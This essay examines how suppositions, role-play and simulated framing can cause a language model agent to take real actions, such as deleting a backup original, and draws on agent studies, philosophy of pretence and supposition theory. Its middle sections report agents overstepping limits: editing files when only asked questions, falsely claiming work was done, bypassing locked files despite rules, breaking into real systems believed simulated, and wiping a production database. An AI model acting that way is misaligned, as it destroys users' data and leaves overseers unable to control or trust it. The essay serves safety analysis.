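# Keeping suppositions and role-play from causing real actions by language model agents

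## How a supposition can reach an agent's actions

A language model agent is a language model connected to tools. Software carries out some of the text the model writes by running a command, editing a file or sending a message. A supposition is a proposition that someone accepts temporarily, for the sake of argument, without believing it. People often give agents suppositions when they ask what would happen if a server failed, ask for a plan before any work begins, set up a role-play, or put the agent in a made-up company to see how it behaves. The agent is then working with content that may not be true, but it can usually still take real actions. The problem is to let the agent reason freely within a supposition without the supposition causing real actions.

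### The agent loop

Most agents run on the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, the standing instructions and a description of the available tools into one text, the prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens, which the software converts back into text. This text is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model writes its final message.

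Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what is in its context window, the limited number of tokens it can process at once. In Codex, each new prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt, so a sentence from the first minute is still there an hour later. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

Only part of what the model writes has any effect outside the conversation. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) defines the action at step t as aₜ = ξ(yₜ), where yₜ is the text the model generates and ξ is a parser, a fixed program that extracts the executable command from that text. This gives some protection, because writing "I would now delete the folder" does not delete it. But a parser of this kind recognizes commands by their form, so it extracts a well-formed delete command whether the reasoning before it concerned the actual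 folder or an imagined one.

### One stream of tokens

Instructions, stories, error messages and suppositions all reach the model in the same way. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", often with special control tokens that identify who wrote each message. In Codex, every item also has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority). These marks show who is speaking and how much weight the words deserve, but not whether the speaker meant them as fact. If one user types "the backup check has passed" as a report and another types it as the premise of a thought experiment, the clause reaches the model as the same words under the same role. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026)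 points out that once a standard model has converted tokens into vectors, no built-in tag separates trusted text from untrusted. Nor does one separate fact from fiction.

The model has to use the wording around a passage to judge how to treat it, and it can do this up to a point. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 500 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a false statement of the answer. The model gave the false answer 72.4% of the time when the statement had no label, 95.6% when it was labelled "Instruction:", and 11.4% when it was labelled "Example:". Ignorance explains little of this, since the model answered 85.4% of the questions correctly without the false statements. The outer label also overrode the inner one, as the model gave the false answer only 5.8% of the time when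 a false "Instruction:" was placed inside an "Example:". The false statements had almost no effect on arithmetic problems, where the model had to work through the problem and could not simply reuse the statement.

Finding where a passage ends seems to be harder. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, had 20 models edit pasted text with a casual remark from the user on the line below. The models incorporated the remark into the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases, depending on the model. Separating the two with a blank line did not significantly reduce this rate for any model. Explicit boundary markers reduced it for 19 of the 20, including Claude Opus 4.8, where it fell from 19.0% to 2.0%. The remarks were harmless and involved no suppositions, so this is evidence only by analogy. But suppositions raise the same problem, because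 the person who writes "suppose the check has passed" knows where the supposition ends, while the text may not show it.

### The backup example

For example, an administrator is using an agent to move a company's customer records to a new server. The agent can run commands on both machines and has copied the records, but the backup check, a program that compares the copy with the original, has not run yet. The administrator is thinking ahead and asks the agent to suppose that the check has passed and say what it would do next.

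If the copy has been verified, "Delete the original" is a sound answer, because the old server is being retired and the original is redundant. But if the agent runs the deletion as a command, the original is gone before anyone has checked the copy, and if the copy is damaged, the company has lost its records. There was no evidence about the copy in the administrator's question, so the copy is no more likely to be intact than it was before the administrator asked.

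A supposition can lead to a real action in at least two ways. In the first, an administrator asks the agent to suppose the backup check has passed and say what it would do next, and the model makes the tool call instead of describing it. In the second, which is easier to miss, the agent answers in words that it would delete the original, and the conversation moves on. Forty steps later, the administrator asks it to finish the migration. The context now contains the clause "the backup check has passed" and the agent's own earlier line about deleting the original. If the model overlooks the word "suppose", or the harness dropped it when shortening the conversation, deletion looks like the next step.

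A hypothetical frame consists of supposed, fictional, role-played or simulated content and whatever marks it as such. In the story, the frame is the word "suppose", the premise about the check and whatever follows from that premise. A leak is an action that results from a mistake about what a frame covers. Acting because of a supposition is not necessarily a leak. For example, an agent uses a supposition correctly if it reasons "suppose the copy is corrupt, then deleting would be a catastrophe" and therefore runs the check first.

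### Two directions of error

In one direction, assumed content passes for real. Machines managed this long before language models. On 9 November 1979 an officer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, accidentally loaded a war games tape into a live warning computer, and according to UPI (2019) the system could not tell the drill from a real attack. (GAO, the US Congress's audit office, described it more drily as test data in the operational missile warning system.)

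In everyday use, an agent may treat a question as an order. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a second model continue as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions and making up the tool results. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked how feasible one change would be, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." These rates probably overstate the harm. A human reviewer disagreed with the automatic judge on 3 of 10 sampled sessions, and in all three the agent had edited only comments, Markdown or a context document. Asking about a change is also a weaker frame than saying "suppose", but the agent makes the same mistake as in the backup story by actually doing what someone might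 do.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as an assumed one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in July 2026 that Claude had treated real systems on the internet as part of a security exercise after its instructions described the environment as a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four such break-ins. In the backup story, this would happen if an administrator wrongly told the agent that both servers were practice copies, and the agent deleted the original, believing this was a harmless drill.

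Reducing one of these two errors increases the other. An agent that readily concludes "this is only hypothetical" will seldom act on a made-up premise, but it will be careless with a real server that looks fake. An agent that readily takes everything as real will be careful with that server but will act on made-up premises more often.

### Leaks and neighbouring failures

The original could also disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with frames, and it matters which, because the remedies differ.

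One is a plain factual error. If the check did run, but on the wrong folder, and reported a pass, the agent would have a false belief. A model's "belief" here means what its answers, actions and internal activations indicate it treats as true, with no claim about a mind. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* covers a real case of roughly this sort, in which an agent wiped the production database of a company called PocketOS. Nobody had asked the agent to suppose anything. The model's explanation afterwards was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the rehearsal version of the system, and had not verified this. That explanation is itself generated text, so it is limited evidence of the model's reasons.

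*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination in agents, separates actions that are merely wrong from actions that rest on fabricated or misperceived information. A leak in the first direction belongs with the misperceived kind, because the word "suppose" was in the context and the agent mistook the status of what followed it. Leaks in the second direction are closer to factual error, since "this is a drill" is a false belief. They differ from other factual errors because the belief is about the frame, so it affects how the agent handles everything inside it, however accurately the agent perceives the details.

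Disobedience is a separate case, in which the agent registers the instruction and acts against it. A fairly clear example comes from another of Lim and Neo's tests, where the agent needed to edit a file that the system had locked. The three models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. They might have mistaken the lock for a broken permission, so Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against editing locked files. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra then stopped bypassing the lock entirely. The judge still flagged Kimi K3 in 13 sessions, and in one of them it restated the rule in its reasoning and continued, "I need to work around it." *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats out-of-scope actions in general as a problem of authorization, separate from lack of skill. A leak can lead to such an action, but agents also overstep when no frame is present.

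It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent lost track of a restriction or overrode it. The code editor Cursor has a "plan mode", in which the agent should plan changes and make none. In March 2026, Carlos_Pineiro complained in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode* that the agent had implemented a feature during planning. Staff confirmed a known issue, which they later reported as fixed. They advised starting a fresh chat, because the restriction held more reliably early in a session. That sounds more like an agent losing track of the mode in a long context than overriding it, though it is one remark on a support forum. Another forum thread, *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, concerns an agent that ran destructive commands despite the words "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". This case looks worse, but the thread doesn't establish whether the agent lost track of the mode or overrode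 it.

To lie, an agent must assert something it treats as false. If it tells the administrator that the check has passed when its own reasoning shows that the check never ran, it is lying or doing something very similar, whereas the same statement made within the supposition deceives nobody.

If the agent in the backup example acted because it took a supposition for a fact, reminding it that "the check has passed" was only a supposition should fix the problem. The reminder wouldn't help if the check ran on the wrong folder or if the agent was ignoring its instructions.

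### Why a ban on suppositions is no answer

Too much depends on supposition for agents to do without it. Eva, Shear and Fitelson, in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, count making predictions, forming plans and regretting past decisions among the activities that suppositions guide, and they quote Bertrand Russell's remark that without supposition "inference would be inexplicable". An agent that cannot suppose a check has passed cannot plan a migration that depends on it, or notice in advance that one step will destroy something a later step needs. Supposing often makes an agent safer. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that, before clicking "Purchase", imagines the resulting page without touching the live site, so that it can change its plan if the page shows an unintended charge.

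In experiments, imagining outcomes has helped agents even when much of what they imagined was wrong. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, had agents do household chores in a text game and, before each move, write down what they expected each candidate action to reveal. Over 134 games, the success rate of one model, Qwen-27B, rose from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as high as when it saw the true results in advance (88.8%). Yet two thirds of the objects it imagined finding were not there. Chen and Chen argue that the exercise mostly restates what the agent already knows when it chooses an action. A note that only repeated earlier observations produced two thirds of the gain.

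An imagined outcome also led a smaller model, Llama-8B, to choose a useless move. The model was at a garbage can where it had already seen the CD it needed, and it initially rated taking the CD as the best move, at 7.34 on a nine-point scale. It then imagined "going to" the garbage can, where it already was, and predicted that it would arrive and find the CD. Its rating of that move rose from 6.82 to 7.47, so it chose the move over taking the CD. When shown the true result, which was that nothing happens, the model rated the move 5.04. I hesitate to call this a leak, because the planner was meant to use the imagined result and the error was in the forecast. But it does show how directly an imagined outcome can affect an actual choice.

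Testing also requires suppositions. Air defence crews have to rehearse attacks that are not happening, and developers have to find out what an agent would do with a customer database before they give it access to one. Lim and Neo could count how often Kimi K3 edits files without a request only because a second model invented the user and the tool results. A ban on suppositions would be nearly impossible to enforce, because they also appear in the documents an agent opens and in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. A model makes a small supposition each time it writes "if the check fails, then" in that text.

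## Belief, supposition, acceptance and pretence

People also suppose things often, and they seldom act on a supposition by mistake. Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain how people avoid this. Much of this work is about children's games, but it also bears on the administrator's question, because someone can take the sentence "the backup check has passed" in at least four ways: they can believe it, suppose it, accept it for a particular purpose, or pretend that it is true.

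### Four attitudes

Belief is the most constrained of the four attitudes. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, gives it six features. People cannot believe something at will, even for money. Belief aims at truth, evidence shapes it, and a person's beliefs ought to fit together. It doesn't depend on context, so nobody believes something only on Wednesdays. It also comes in degrees, which show in the bets a person would take. Belief's standard role in action is to combine with a desire to produce behaviour that would satisfy the desire if the belief were true. Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, gives the example of someone who wants a beer, believes there is one in the fridge and so goes to the fridge.

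David Hume's example of a man hanging at a great height in a metal cage is a hard case. The man knows the cage will hold, but he trembles, and the philosopher David Velleman adds that he may also cling to the bars. Judged by Engel's features, the man believes he is safe, because his evidence is that the cage is sound and he would presumably bet on it if offered the chance. Something other than belief therefore makes him cling. This is a more sensible answer than defining belief as whatever makes people behave as though something were true, which would imply that the man believes he is about to fall.

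Supposing something requires much less than believing it. A person can suppose nearly anything at will, without evidence or belief, and drop it when the argument is over. People can also suppose what they already believe. An administrator who has watched the check pass can still say "suppose it passed" to work out what follows, and this is still a supposition.

Acceptance is harder to classify, because people do act on it. L. Jonathan Cohen, whom Engel quotes, defined accepting as having "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p", where p is any proposition. Someone with this policy uses p as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a certain context, whether or not p feels true. Cohen's example is a lawyer who believes a client is guilty but accepts, for the purposes of the trial, that the client is innocent. The lawyer argues for the client's innocence before a real jury,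 but would rely on the belief that the client is guilty if a friend asked whether to hire the client as a bookkeeper.

Michael Bratman's example is a woman who wants to build a house and isn't sure she can afford it. She accepts the highest of the estimates she has received and checks whether she has enough money to start. If someone offered her a bet on the final cost, she would reason from a more realistic figure. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that this attitude is neither belief nor mere supposition nor mere pretence, and that practical pressures can make it reasonable. One such pressure is that some errors cost more than others. By that standard, the administrator has good reason to accept that the copy is damaged until the check has run, and no comparable reason to accept that it is intact. (Robert Stalnaker used "acceptance" more broadly,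 for a family of attitudes that includes both belief and supposition. Here it has Cohen's and Bratman's narrower sense.)

Pretence involves doing something. Van Leeuwen (2011), in *Imagination Is Where the Action Is*, avoids much confusion by using "pretend" for bodily behaviour and "imagine" for what goes on in the mind. Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, define pretending that p, as a first approximation, as behaving in a way similar to how one would behave if p were the case. This definition is too broad, because someone who mistakes a garden hose for a snake and jumps back behaves as if it were a snake but isn't pretending. Ori Friedman and Alan Leslie raised objections of this kind, which persuaded Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, to revise the theory so that pretenders have to be playing a kind of game. Pretence also seems to require an intention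 to act as if something were so. According to work reviewed in *Pretense and imagination* (Liao and Gendler, 2011), children of two or three can already tell a person who is pretending from one who is trying to do something and failing.

### Why the difference must involve action

If the administrator supposes that the check has passed, and a colleague believes it, they may have exactly the same sentence in mind. Both can conclude that the original is redundant. Yet only the colleague has any business deleting it. The general argument goes like this:

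1. A supposition can have the same content as a belief.
2. It can lead to the same inferences.
3. People who merely suppose or imagine something do not, in general, do what they would do if they believed it.
4. So the difference between supposing and believing must include how each is connected to action.

Nichols and Stich asked ten college students to act out various scenes. In a pretend fast-food restaurant, a customer handed over $20 in play money for an order costing $4.85, and the cashier gave back $15.15. The cashier inferred the change by the same subtraction that a real sale would have required.

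The claim about behaviour needs more defence, because Velleman rejected it. In his main example, a child pretending to be a thirsty elephant uses a chair as a pail of water and an arm as a trunk, and goes to drink. According to Velleman, imagining moves the child just as a belief would, to do what would satisfy an elephant's wish for water if the imagined scene were real. He concluded that beliefs must differ from imaginings in what controls them. Something in the mind regulates beliefs so that they track the truth, but nothing does this for imaginings.

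Van Leeuwen answers with a story about Josh, who inherits one of his uncle's two houses. One is on the beach, and the other is inland in an area full of rats. Whichever house Josh inherits, he vividly imagines having inherited the other. He has the same two thoughts either way, but the one he believes in one case is the one he imagines in the other. If he gets the beach house, he looks for deals on grills and surfboards, and if he gets the inland one, he looks for an exterminator. If imagining had all of belief's effects on behaviour, he would do the same in both cases.

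Velleman could instead make the weaker claim that imagining sometimes moves people in the way belief does. That's plausible, but it no longer supports his conclusion, because belief and imagining could still differ in *when* they move people. Van Leeuwen thinks this is how they differ. On his view, beliefs can guide action in any setting, while imaginings guide it only in some settings, and only when a belief about the setting allows them to.

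He illustrates this with a game from his childhood. He was fighting imaginary monsters with a stick when his friend Chris, who was walking through a muddy field, shouted that he was stuck. Van Leeuwen told Chris to use his magic powers. He knew the mud was real and didn't want to walk through it, so his ordinary beliefs were already guiding what he did in the game. Chris said no, he was *really* stuck. Van Leeuwen forgot about the monsters and went to free Chris's boot, and then they went back to playing.

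Imagining that Chris was free and that it was safe to go on playing would not have helped. Van Leeuwen argues for this with a regress. Suppose a person could act on imaginings merely by imagining that a game was under way. That second imagining would also guide action only in the right setting, so the person would need a further representation of that setting, and so on without end. To stop the regress, the person must have a plain belief about where they are and what they are doing.

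This seems right, and it applies to agents too. An agent's judgement that a frame applies is an ordinary belief, so it needs evidence, as Claude's break-ins showed.

### The Possible World Box and its rivals

Leslie devised a tea party for two-year-olds that has become the standard test for theories of pretence. The child "fills" two toy cups from an empty bottle. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it, puts it back and asks which cup is empty. Langland-Hassan reports in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief* that all ten children pointed to the cup the experimenter had turned over, although both had been empty throughout.

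The children reasoned just as they would have with real tea, which the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls mirroring. But they still believed that both cups were empty, and children who talk into a banana do not come to think that some bananas are telephones. Leslie described the representations behind pretence as "quarantined". For agents, quarantine means keeping supposed or pretended content from guiding action as belief does.

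It also seems to hold in adults, though the evidence from Nichols and Stich is thin. In an informal interview with no comparison group, they asked their students whether it had ever seemed to them that they were really in a restaurant, and all of them said no. Nichols and Stich also describe a more interesting experiment by Alison Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter. Three- and four-year-olds almost always remembered what they had pretended, but most of the three-year-olds could not report what they themselves had falsely believed a little earlier. So even small children remember a pretence as a pretence after it ends.

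Nichols and Stich explain this with the Possible World Box. A "box" in their diagrams is a set of mental states that work in the same way, not a place in the brain. When a game begins, the premise "we are having a tea party" goes into the Possible World Box, along with everything the person believes. A mechanism called the UpDater then removes or changes whatever conflicts with the premise, much as people revise their beliefs when they learn something new. Ordinary inference works on what is left, which produces mirroring. The premise never enters the Belief Box, so the person never comes to believe it.

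Leslie's theory has no such box. Instead, the mind puts something like quotation marks around a pretend representation, so that it loses its usual consequences. Stich and Tarzia regard this as the same idea in a different notation, because both versions depend on the mind processing the representation differently. The same standard is demanding for language models. Putting the word "suppose" in front of a sentence quarantines it only if the model processes the sentence differently as a result.

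So far the theory explains how someone can imagine a tea party, but not why they would pick up a cup. Nichols and Stich explain the action with an ordinary belief and an ordinary desire. A person pretending to be a train has a conditional belief, roughly "if I were a train, I would make jerky movements and say 'chugga chugga, choo choo'", and a real desire to behave somewhat as a train would. Together these produce the movements in the same way that beliefs and desires produce any other action. On this account, imagining affects action only by supplying beliefs about what would happen.

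Van Leeuwen thinks this gets ordinary pretending wrong. He once saw two comic improvisers who were pretending to duel mount imaginary pterodactyls and begin to joust. Neither of them believed "if I were in a duel, I would mount a pterodactyl". Someone playing a doctor can also choose whether to perform an operation or refuse, and it would be odd if choosing to refuse meant acquiring the belief "if I were a doctor, I would refuse". And people can pretend in layers. An adult might play a child who is playing a dinosaur, and it's unclear what it would mean to believe "if I were a child, then if I were a dinosaur, I would hunt".

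These objections are good, but they may count against the formula more than the idea behind it. Nichols and Stich write "would (or might)", which weakens the objection about choice. The layered case looks less strange if the belief is "if I were this child, I would be pretending to be a dinosaur". Nichols and Stich avoid that repair because they think small children can pretend without having the concept of pretending. Adults have the concept, so the repair seems available in their case.

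Van Leeuwen holds that imagining produces pretence without a belief in between. For example, a person pictures a monkey leaping about with a banana and copies the picture. In this account, beliefs help determine what the person imagines and may veto an action. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) raises the difficulty that a person can daydream in great detail about being in Spain without moving, so imagery alone doesn't explain why anyone starts to act or chooses one movement over another. The philosopher Lucy O'Brien had made the related point that the child in Velleman's elephant example has to believe that an arm can stand for a trunk before the imagining can lead to any movement of the arm.

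The 2026 paper nevertheless proposes that an imagined way of acting can move someone directly if they want the goal and are confident enough that the action will achieve it. This confidence may be just a feeling of certainty, and social settings such as a shared game strengthen it. If this is correct, a person absorbed in a game with others could take an action without ever having judged that it would work. The proposal is new, and the paper supports it with philosophical argument but no experiment of its own.

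Langland-Hassan rejects the extra attitude. He points out that Bob can insinuate that the governor is a crook without having an "insinuation box" in his head, so the fact that people imagine things doesn't show that they have an imagination box. He explains the tea party using only perceptions, beliefs and desires. The child sees the experimenter start a game and wants to join in. She believes that if he had poured tea into both cups, both would now be full, and that she should therefore act as if they were. When he turns the green cup over, she uses her knowledge that liquid spills out of overturned cups to infer that if there had been tea in it, it would now be empty. She points to the green cup because that is how to play the game.

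The child never thinks "the cup is full" during this sequence. She thinks only about what would be so if someone had poured tea, and what she thinks is true, so there is nothing to quarantine. Critics can ask how she forms these conditional beliefs without first representing the cup as full and working out what follows. Langland-Hassan replies that she needs general knowledge about cups and liquids in any case, and that she can apply it without first representing the false premise. The tea party can't show which theory is right, because both predict that she will point to the same cup.

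The dispute suggests two ways an agent could write down the same thought. It could write a conditional, "If the check had passed, deleting the original would be the next step," which is sound whether or not the check ever passes. It could also write "The check has passed. Next: delete the original," but this is safe only as long as something keeps both sentences separate from the rest of the context. On Langland-Hassan's account, a child who is pretending never has to rely on such a separation.

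### Imaginative contagion

Imagination and pretence are not perfectly quarantined. *Imaginative contagion* (Gendler, 2006) collects cases in which merely imagining or pretending something has effects we would expect only from perceiving or believing it. The examples involve visual and motor imagery, emotions about fiction, and social priming, in which thinking about a type of person is supposed to change how one behaves. The man who clings to the bars of his cage fits this pattern, and so does Abe, a four-year-old boy in a transcript that Nichols and Stich reproduce. When a girl suggested pretending that a monster was coming, Abe refused because it was "too scary".

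Van Leeuwen objects to the word "contagion" because he thinks emotional responses to imagining do more good than harm by preparing people for what might happen. Mental images can be useful in the same way. When he saw a skunk while jogging, he pictured how far it might spray and used that image to judge how much of the street to cross to get around it.

But imagined content can also change what people believe. Liao and Gendler describe an experiment by Deborah Prentice and colleagues in which people read a story containing false statements, such as that sunlight is good for the skin or that most forms of mental illness are contagious. Afterwards they were more inclined to think the statements were true in the real world. Labelling a text as fiction may do little to prevent this. In other research, a narrative influenced readers' beliefs as strongly when researchers presented it as a television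 drama script as when they presented it as a news transcript. One explanation is that people believe what they read by default, and seldom make the extra effort to disbelieve a story.

In 1999, Wheeler, Green and Brock published three repetitions of the experiment by Prentice and colleagues. Stories again changed readers' beliefs, but the repetitions did not reproduce the original finding that readers resisted false statements in stories set at their own university. The effect also has limits. Fantasy novels don't make readers believe in dragons, and Liao and Gendler note that the stories in these experiments were all realistic. Warnings can prevent the effect too. Films that showed smoking in a good light made young people more inclined to smoke, but not when an anti-smoking message came first.

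The evidence for social priming is much weaker. In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that students who spent a few minutes imagining a typical professor scored about 13 percentage points higher on a general knowledge quiz than students who imagined a typical football hooligan. Twenty years later, many laboratories repeated the study using a common procedure. Across the 23 that met all the criteria, with 4,493 participants in total, the difference was 0.14 percentage points. Imagining a professor does not seem to improve quiz scores, so the evidence for contagion has to come from emotions and from stories that resemble fact.

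### Pretend actions are real movements

Pretence is supposed to produce behaviour, whereas contagion is a side effect. A child playing an elephant really moves an arm, and a boy fighting monsters really swings a stick, which will bruise a friend who stands too close. A quarantine therefore has to control which acts a pretence may produce. If it stopped pretended content from causing any action, it would make pretending impossible, along with fire drills and most theatre.

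Nichols and Stich asked one of their students to pretend that she was alone at night and heard a suspicious noise in the basement. She reached for a working telephone in the room and touched 9-1-1, the American emergency number, without pressing the buttons. (Elsewhere they write that she dialled, but took precautions so that the call would not go through.) They think she wanted to behave *similarly* to someone with a burglar in the house, but did not want the police to come. In the same way, children who make mud pies lift them towards their mouths but don't eat them, because they know what mud tastes like.

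In both cases the limit comes from outside the game. Nothing in the burglar story gives the student a reason to leave the buttons alone, and a person with a real burglar downstairs would press them. The pretence prompts her to act out a call, but she doesn't press the buttons because she still believes that the phone works and that real police officers would answer.

An agent that plays a role has the same problem with fewer options. Suppose a user asks it to play a panicking administrator who wipes a database. The line "I'm deleting everything!" is harmless, but a delete command issued in character has the same effect as any other. The student could pretend to dial without placing a call. An agent often can't pretend to make a tool call in the same way, so it has to describe the deletion or carry it out on a copy, which is safe only if the agent is right that it is a copy.

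## Indicative and subjunctive supposition

A person can suppose the same thing in two ways and reach opposite conclusions. The official finding is that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy in Dallas in 1963. Someone who accepts this and supposes that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy will conclude that somebody else did, because Kennedy certainly died of gunshot wounds. If the same person supposes that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, they will naturally conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. The pair comes from an example Ernest Adams published in 1970.

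The first supposition is indicative. The person supposes that something is in fact true and reasons as they would if they learned it. The second is subjunctive. The person considers how things would be if it were true and, as Eva and colleagues describe it, reasons as if a "local miracle" or an ideal intervention had made the supposition true.

Grammar is only a rough guide to which kind of supposition someone means. "If the flag had been up, the King would have been in the castle" sounds subjunctive, but it treats the flag as evidence of where the King is. Often the difference doesn't matter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*, a speaker warns "If you go in you will get hurt" and, after the roof has fallen in, says "if you had gone in you would have got hurt". The difference matters when the supposed event is evidence of something it doesn't cause. For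 example, the result of a backup check is good evidence about the copy but has no effect on it.

### Four theories

A person judging under a supposition can accept or reject a proposition outright, or give it a degree of confidence. Combining these two ways of judging with indicative and subjunctive supposition gives four kinds of theory, and Eva and colleagues choose a standard example of each.

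| | Accept or reject | Degree of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Indicative | AGM revision | Conditionalization |
| Subjunctive | KM update | Imaging |

AGM revision takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It takes the set of a person's beliefs, including everything that logically follows from them, and turns it into a new set that contains the supposition. The new set must be consistent, unless the supposition contradicts itself, and may contain only what follows from the old beliefs and the supposition together. The most distinctive rule, Preservation, requires the person to keep all their beliefs if the supposition is compatible with all of them together.

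Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon's KM update takes each possible world (a complete way things might be) that fits the person's beliefs and separately changes it just enough to make the supposition true. It then accepts whatever holds in all the resulting worlds.

Eva and colleagues show the difference with Philippa, who is looking into a badly lit room. She knows that either the book is on the table and the magazine is on the floor, or the other way round, but she can't see which. She thinks, "Suppose that the book were on the floor." Under AGM revision, she would conclude that the magazine is on the table. That would be right if she had *learned* that the book was on the floor, but moving the book there wouldn't move the magazine. Under KM update, she considers both possibilities. If the book is already on the floor, nothing changes and the magazine is on the table. If the book is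 on the table, it moves to the floor, where the magazine already is. Philippa therefore still doesn't know where the magazine would be.

The numerical theories start from a credence function c, which gives each proposition a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the person is that it is true. Conditionalization defines the credence in X on the indicative supposition S as

c(X | S) = c(X ∧ S) / c(S), provided that c(S) is greater than 0.

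X is the proposition the person is judging, and X ∧ S means that X and S are both true. In effect, the person discards every possibility in which S is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, so that they again add up to 1.

Imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1976, moves probability from world to world instead. Its formula gives the credence in a single world w on the subjunctive supposition S:

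cₛ(w) = c(w) + Σ c(w′) if S is true at w, and cₛ(w) = 0 if S is false at w.

The sum Σ covers every world w′ where S is false and σ(w′, S) = w. The selection function σ picks out the one world closest to w′ where S is true. So each world where S is true keeps its own probability, and all the probability of each world where S is false moves to the closest world where S is true. The person adds up cₛ(w) for all the worlds where a proposition is true to get the credence in that proposition.

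Lewis regarded both conditionalization and imaging as minimal changes, but in different senses. Conditionalization preserves the probability ratios between the remaining possibilities, while imaging never moves probability to a more distant world than necessary.

### The backup example in numbers

In the backup example, the administrator asks the agent to suppose that the check has passed, though it has not run yet. Say the agent considers three worlds possible. The check passes every intact copy, but it also passes a quarter of the corrupt ones.

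| World | Credence now | Supposing indicatively that the check passes | Supposing it subjunctively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy intact, check passes | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| Copy corrupt, check fails | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy corrupt, check passes | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.4 |

The check passes in the first and third worlds, so c(S) is 0.7. Conditionalization gives a credence of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86, that the copy is intact. Imaging moves the 0.3 from the second world to the third, because the closest world where the check passes is one where the copy is just as corrupt and the check fails to detect the corruption. The credence that the copy is intact therefore stays at 0.6.

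The agent's actual credence is also 0.6, and supposing something doesn't change that. Say the agent may delete the original only if it is at least 0.8 confident that the copy is intact. That threshold is far too low for real customer records, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. When the administrator asks what the agent would do if the check had passed, "delete the original" is the correct answer, since 0.86 is above the threshold. After answering, the agent's credence is still 0.6, so it should leave the original alone. It would delete the original only if it kept using 0.86 after the supposition ended.

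An agent that kept using the subjunctive figure would not delete, but only because that figure happens to equal its actual credence. If the administrator asked it to suppose that someone had repaired the copy, imaging would also raise its credence in an intact copy above 0.8, and keeping that number would be just as dangerous.

An agent that stores the 0.86 also has to store the supposition and the judgement made under it. It should not record the number as its confidence in an ordinary sentence, such as "if the check passes, the copy is intact", because Lewis proved that no single proposition has a probability that equals the conditional probability whatever a person's credences are. The obvious candidate, "either the check fails or the copy is intact", has a probability of 0.9 here.

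AGM revision and conditionalization are both theories of indicative supposition, but they can disagree about the same three worlds. Eva and colleagues compare them by assuming that a person believes whatever they have at least a certain level of confidence in. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent believes that the check will give the right result (0.9), and nothing more specific about the copy or the check. Suppose the agent then supposes that the copy is corrupt. This is compatible with its beliefs, so under AGM's Preservation principle it still believes that the check will be right, and concludes that the check will fail. Under conditionalization, that conclusion has a probability of only 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, which is too low for the agent to believe it.

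The numerical answer seems better, since the supposition excludes the intact copies, on which the check is perfectly reliable. An agent that stored its beliefs as plain sentences would overestimate how well the check catches corrupt copies. Eva and colleagues prove that the two theories agree if the person's beliefs are consistent and include all their consequences, and the threshold is no higher than about 0.618. They also find a different condition under which imaging agrees with KM update, but no comparable condition that would make an indicative theory agree with a subjunctive one.

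### A causal account of both kinds

Imaging gave 0.6 only because the selection function moved the second world's probability to the third world. Lewis's formula also allows moving it to the first, on the grounds that passing an intact copy is more normal for a check than missing a corrupt one. The credence in an intact copy would then be 0.9, higher than if the check really had passed. This is clearly wrong, since changing the result of a check doesn't repair any files.

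Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, distinguish the two kinds of supposition using a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability given its direct causes. To suppose something indicatively is to treat it as if one had observed it, so evidence flows along the arrows in both directions. To suppose it subjunctively is to treat it as if someone had brought it about from outside. The reasoner deletes every arrow into the supposed variable, sets the variable to the supposed value, and works out only what follows from it.

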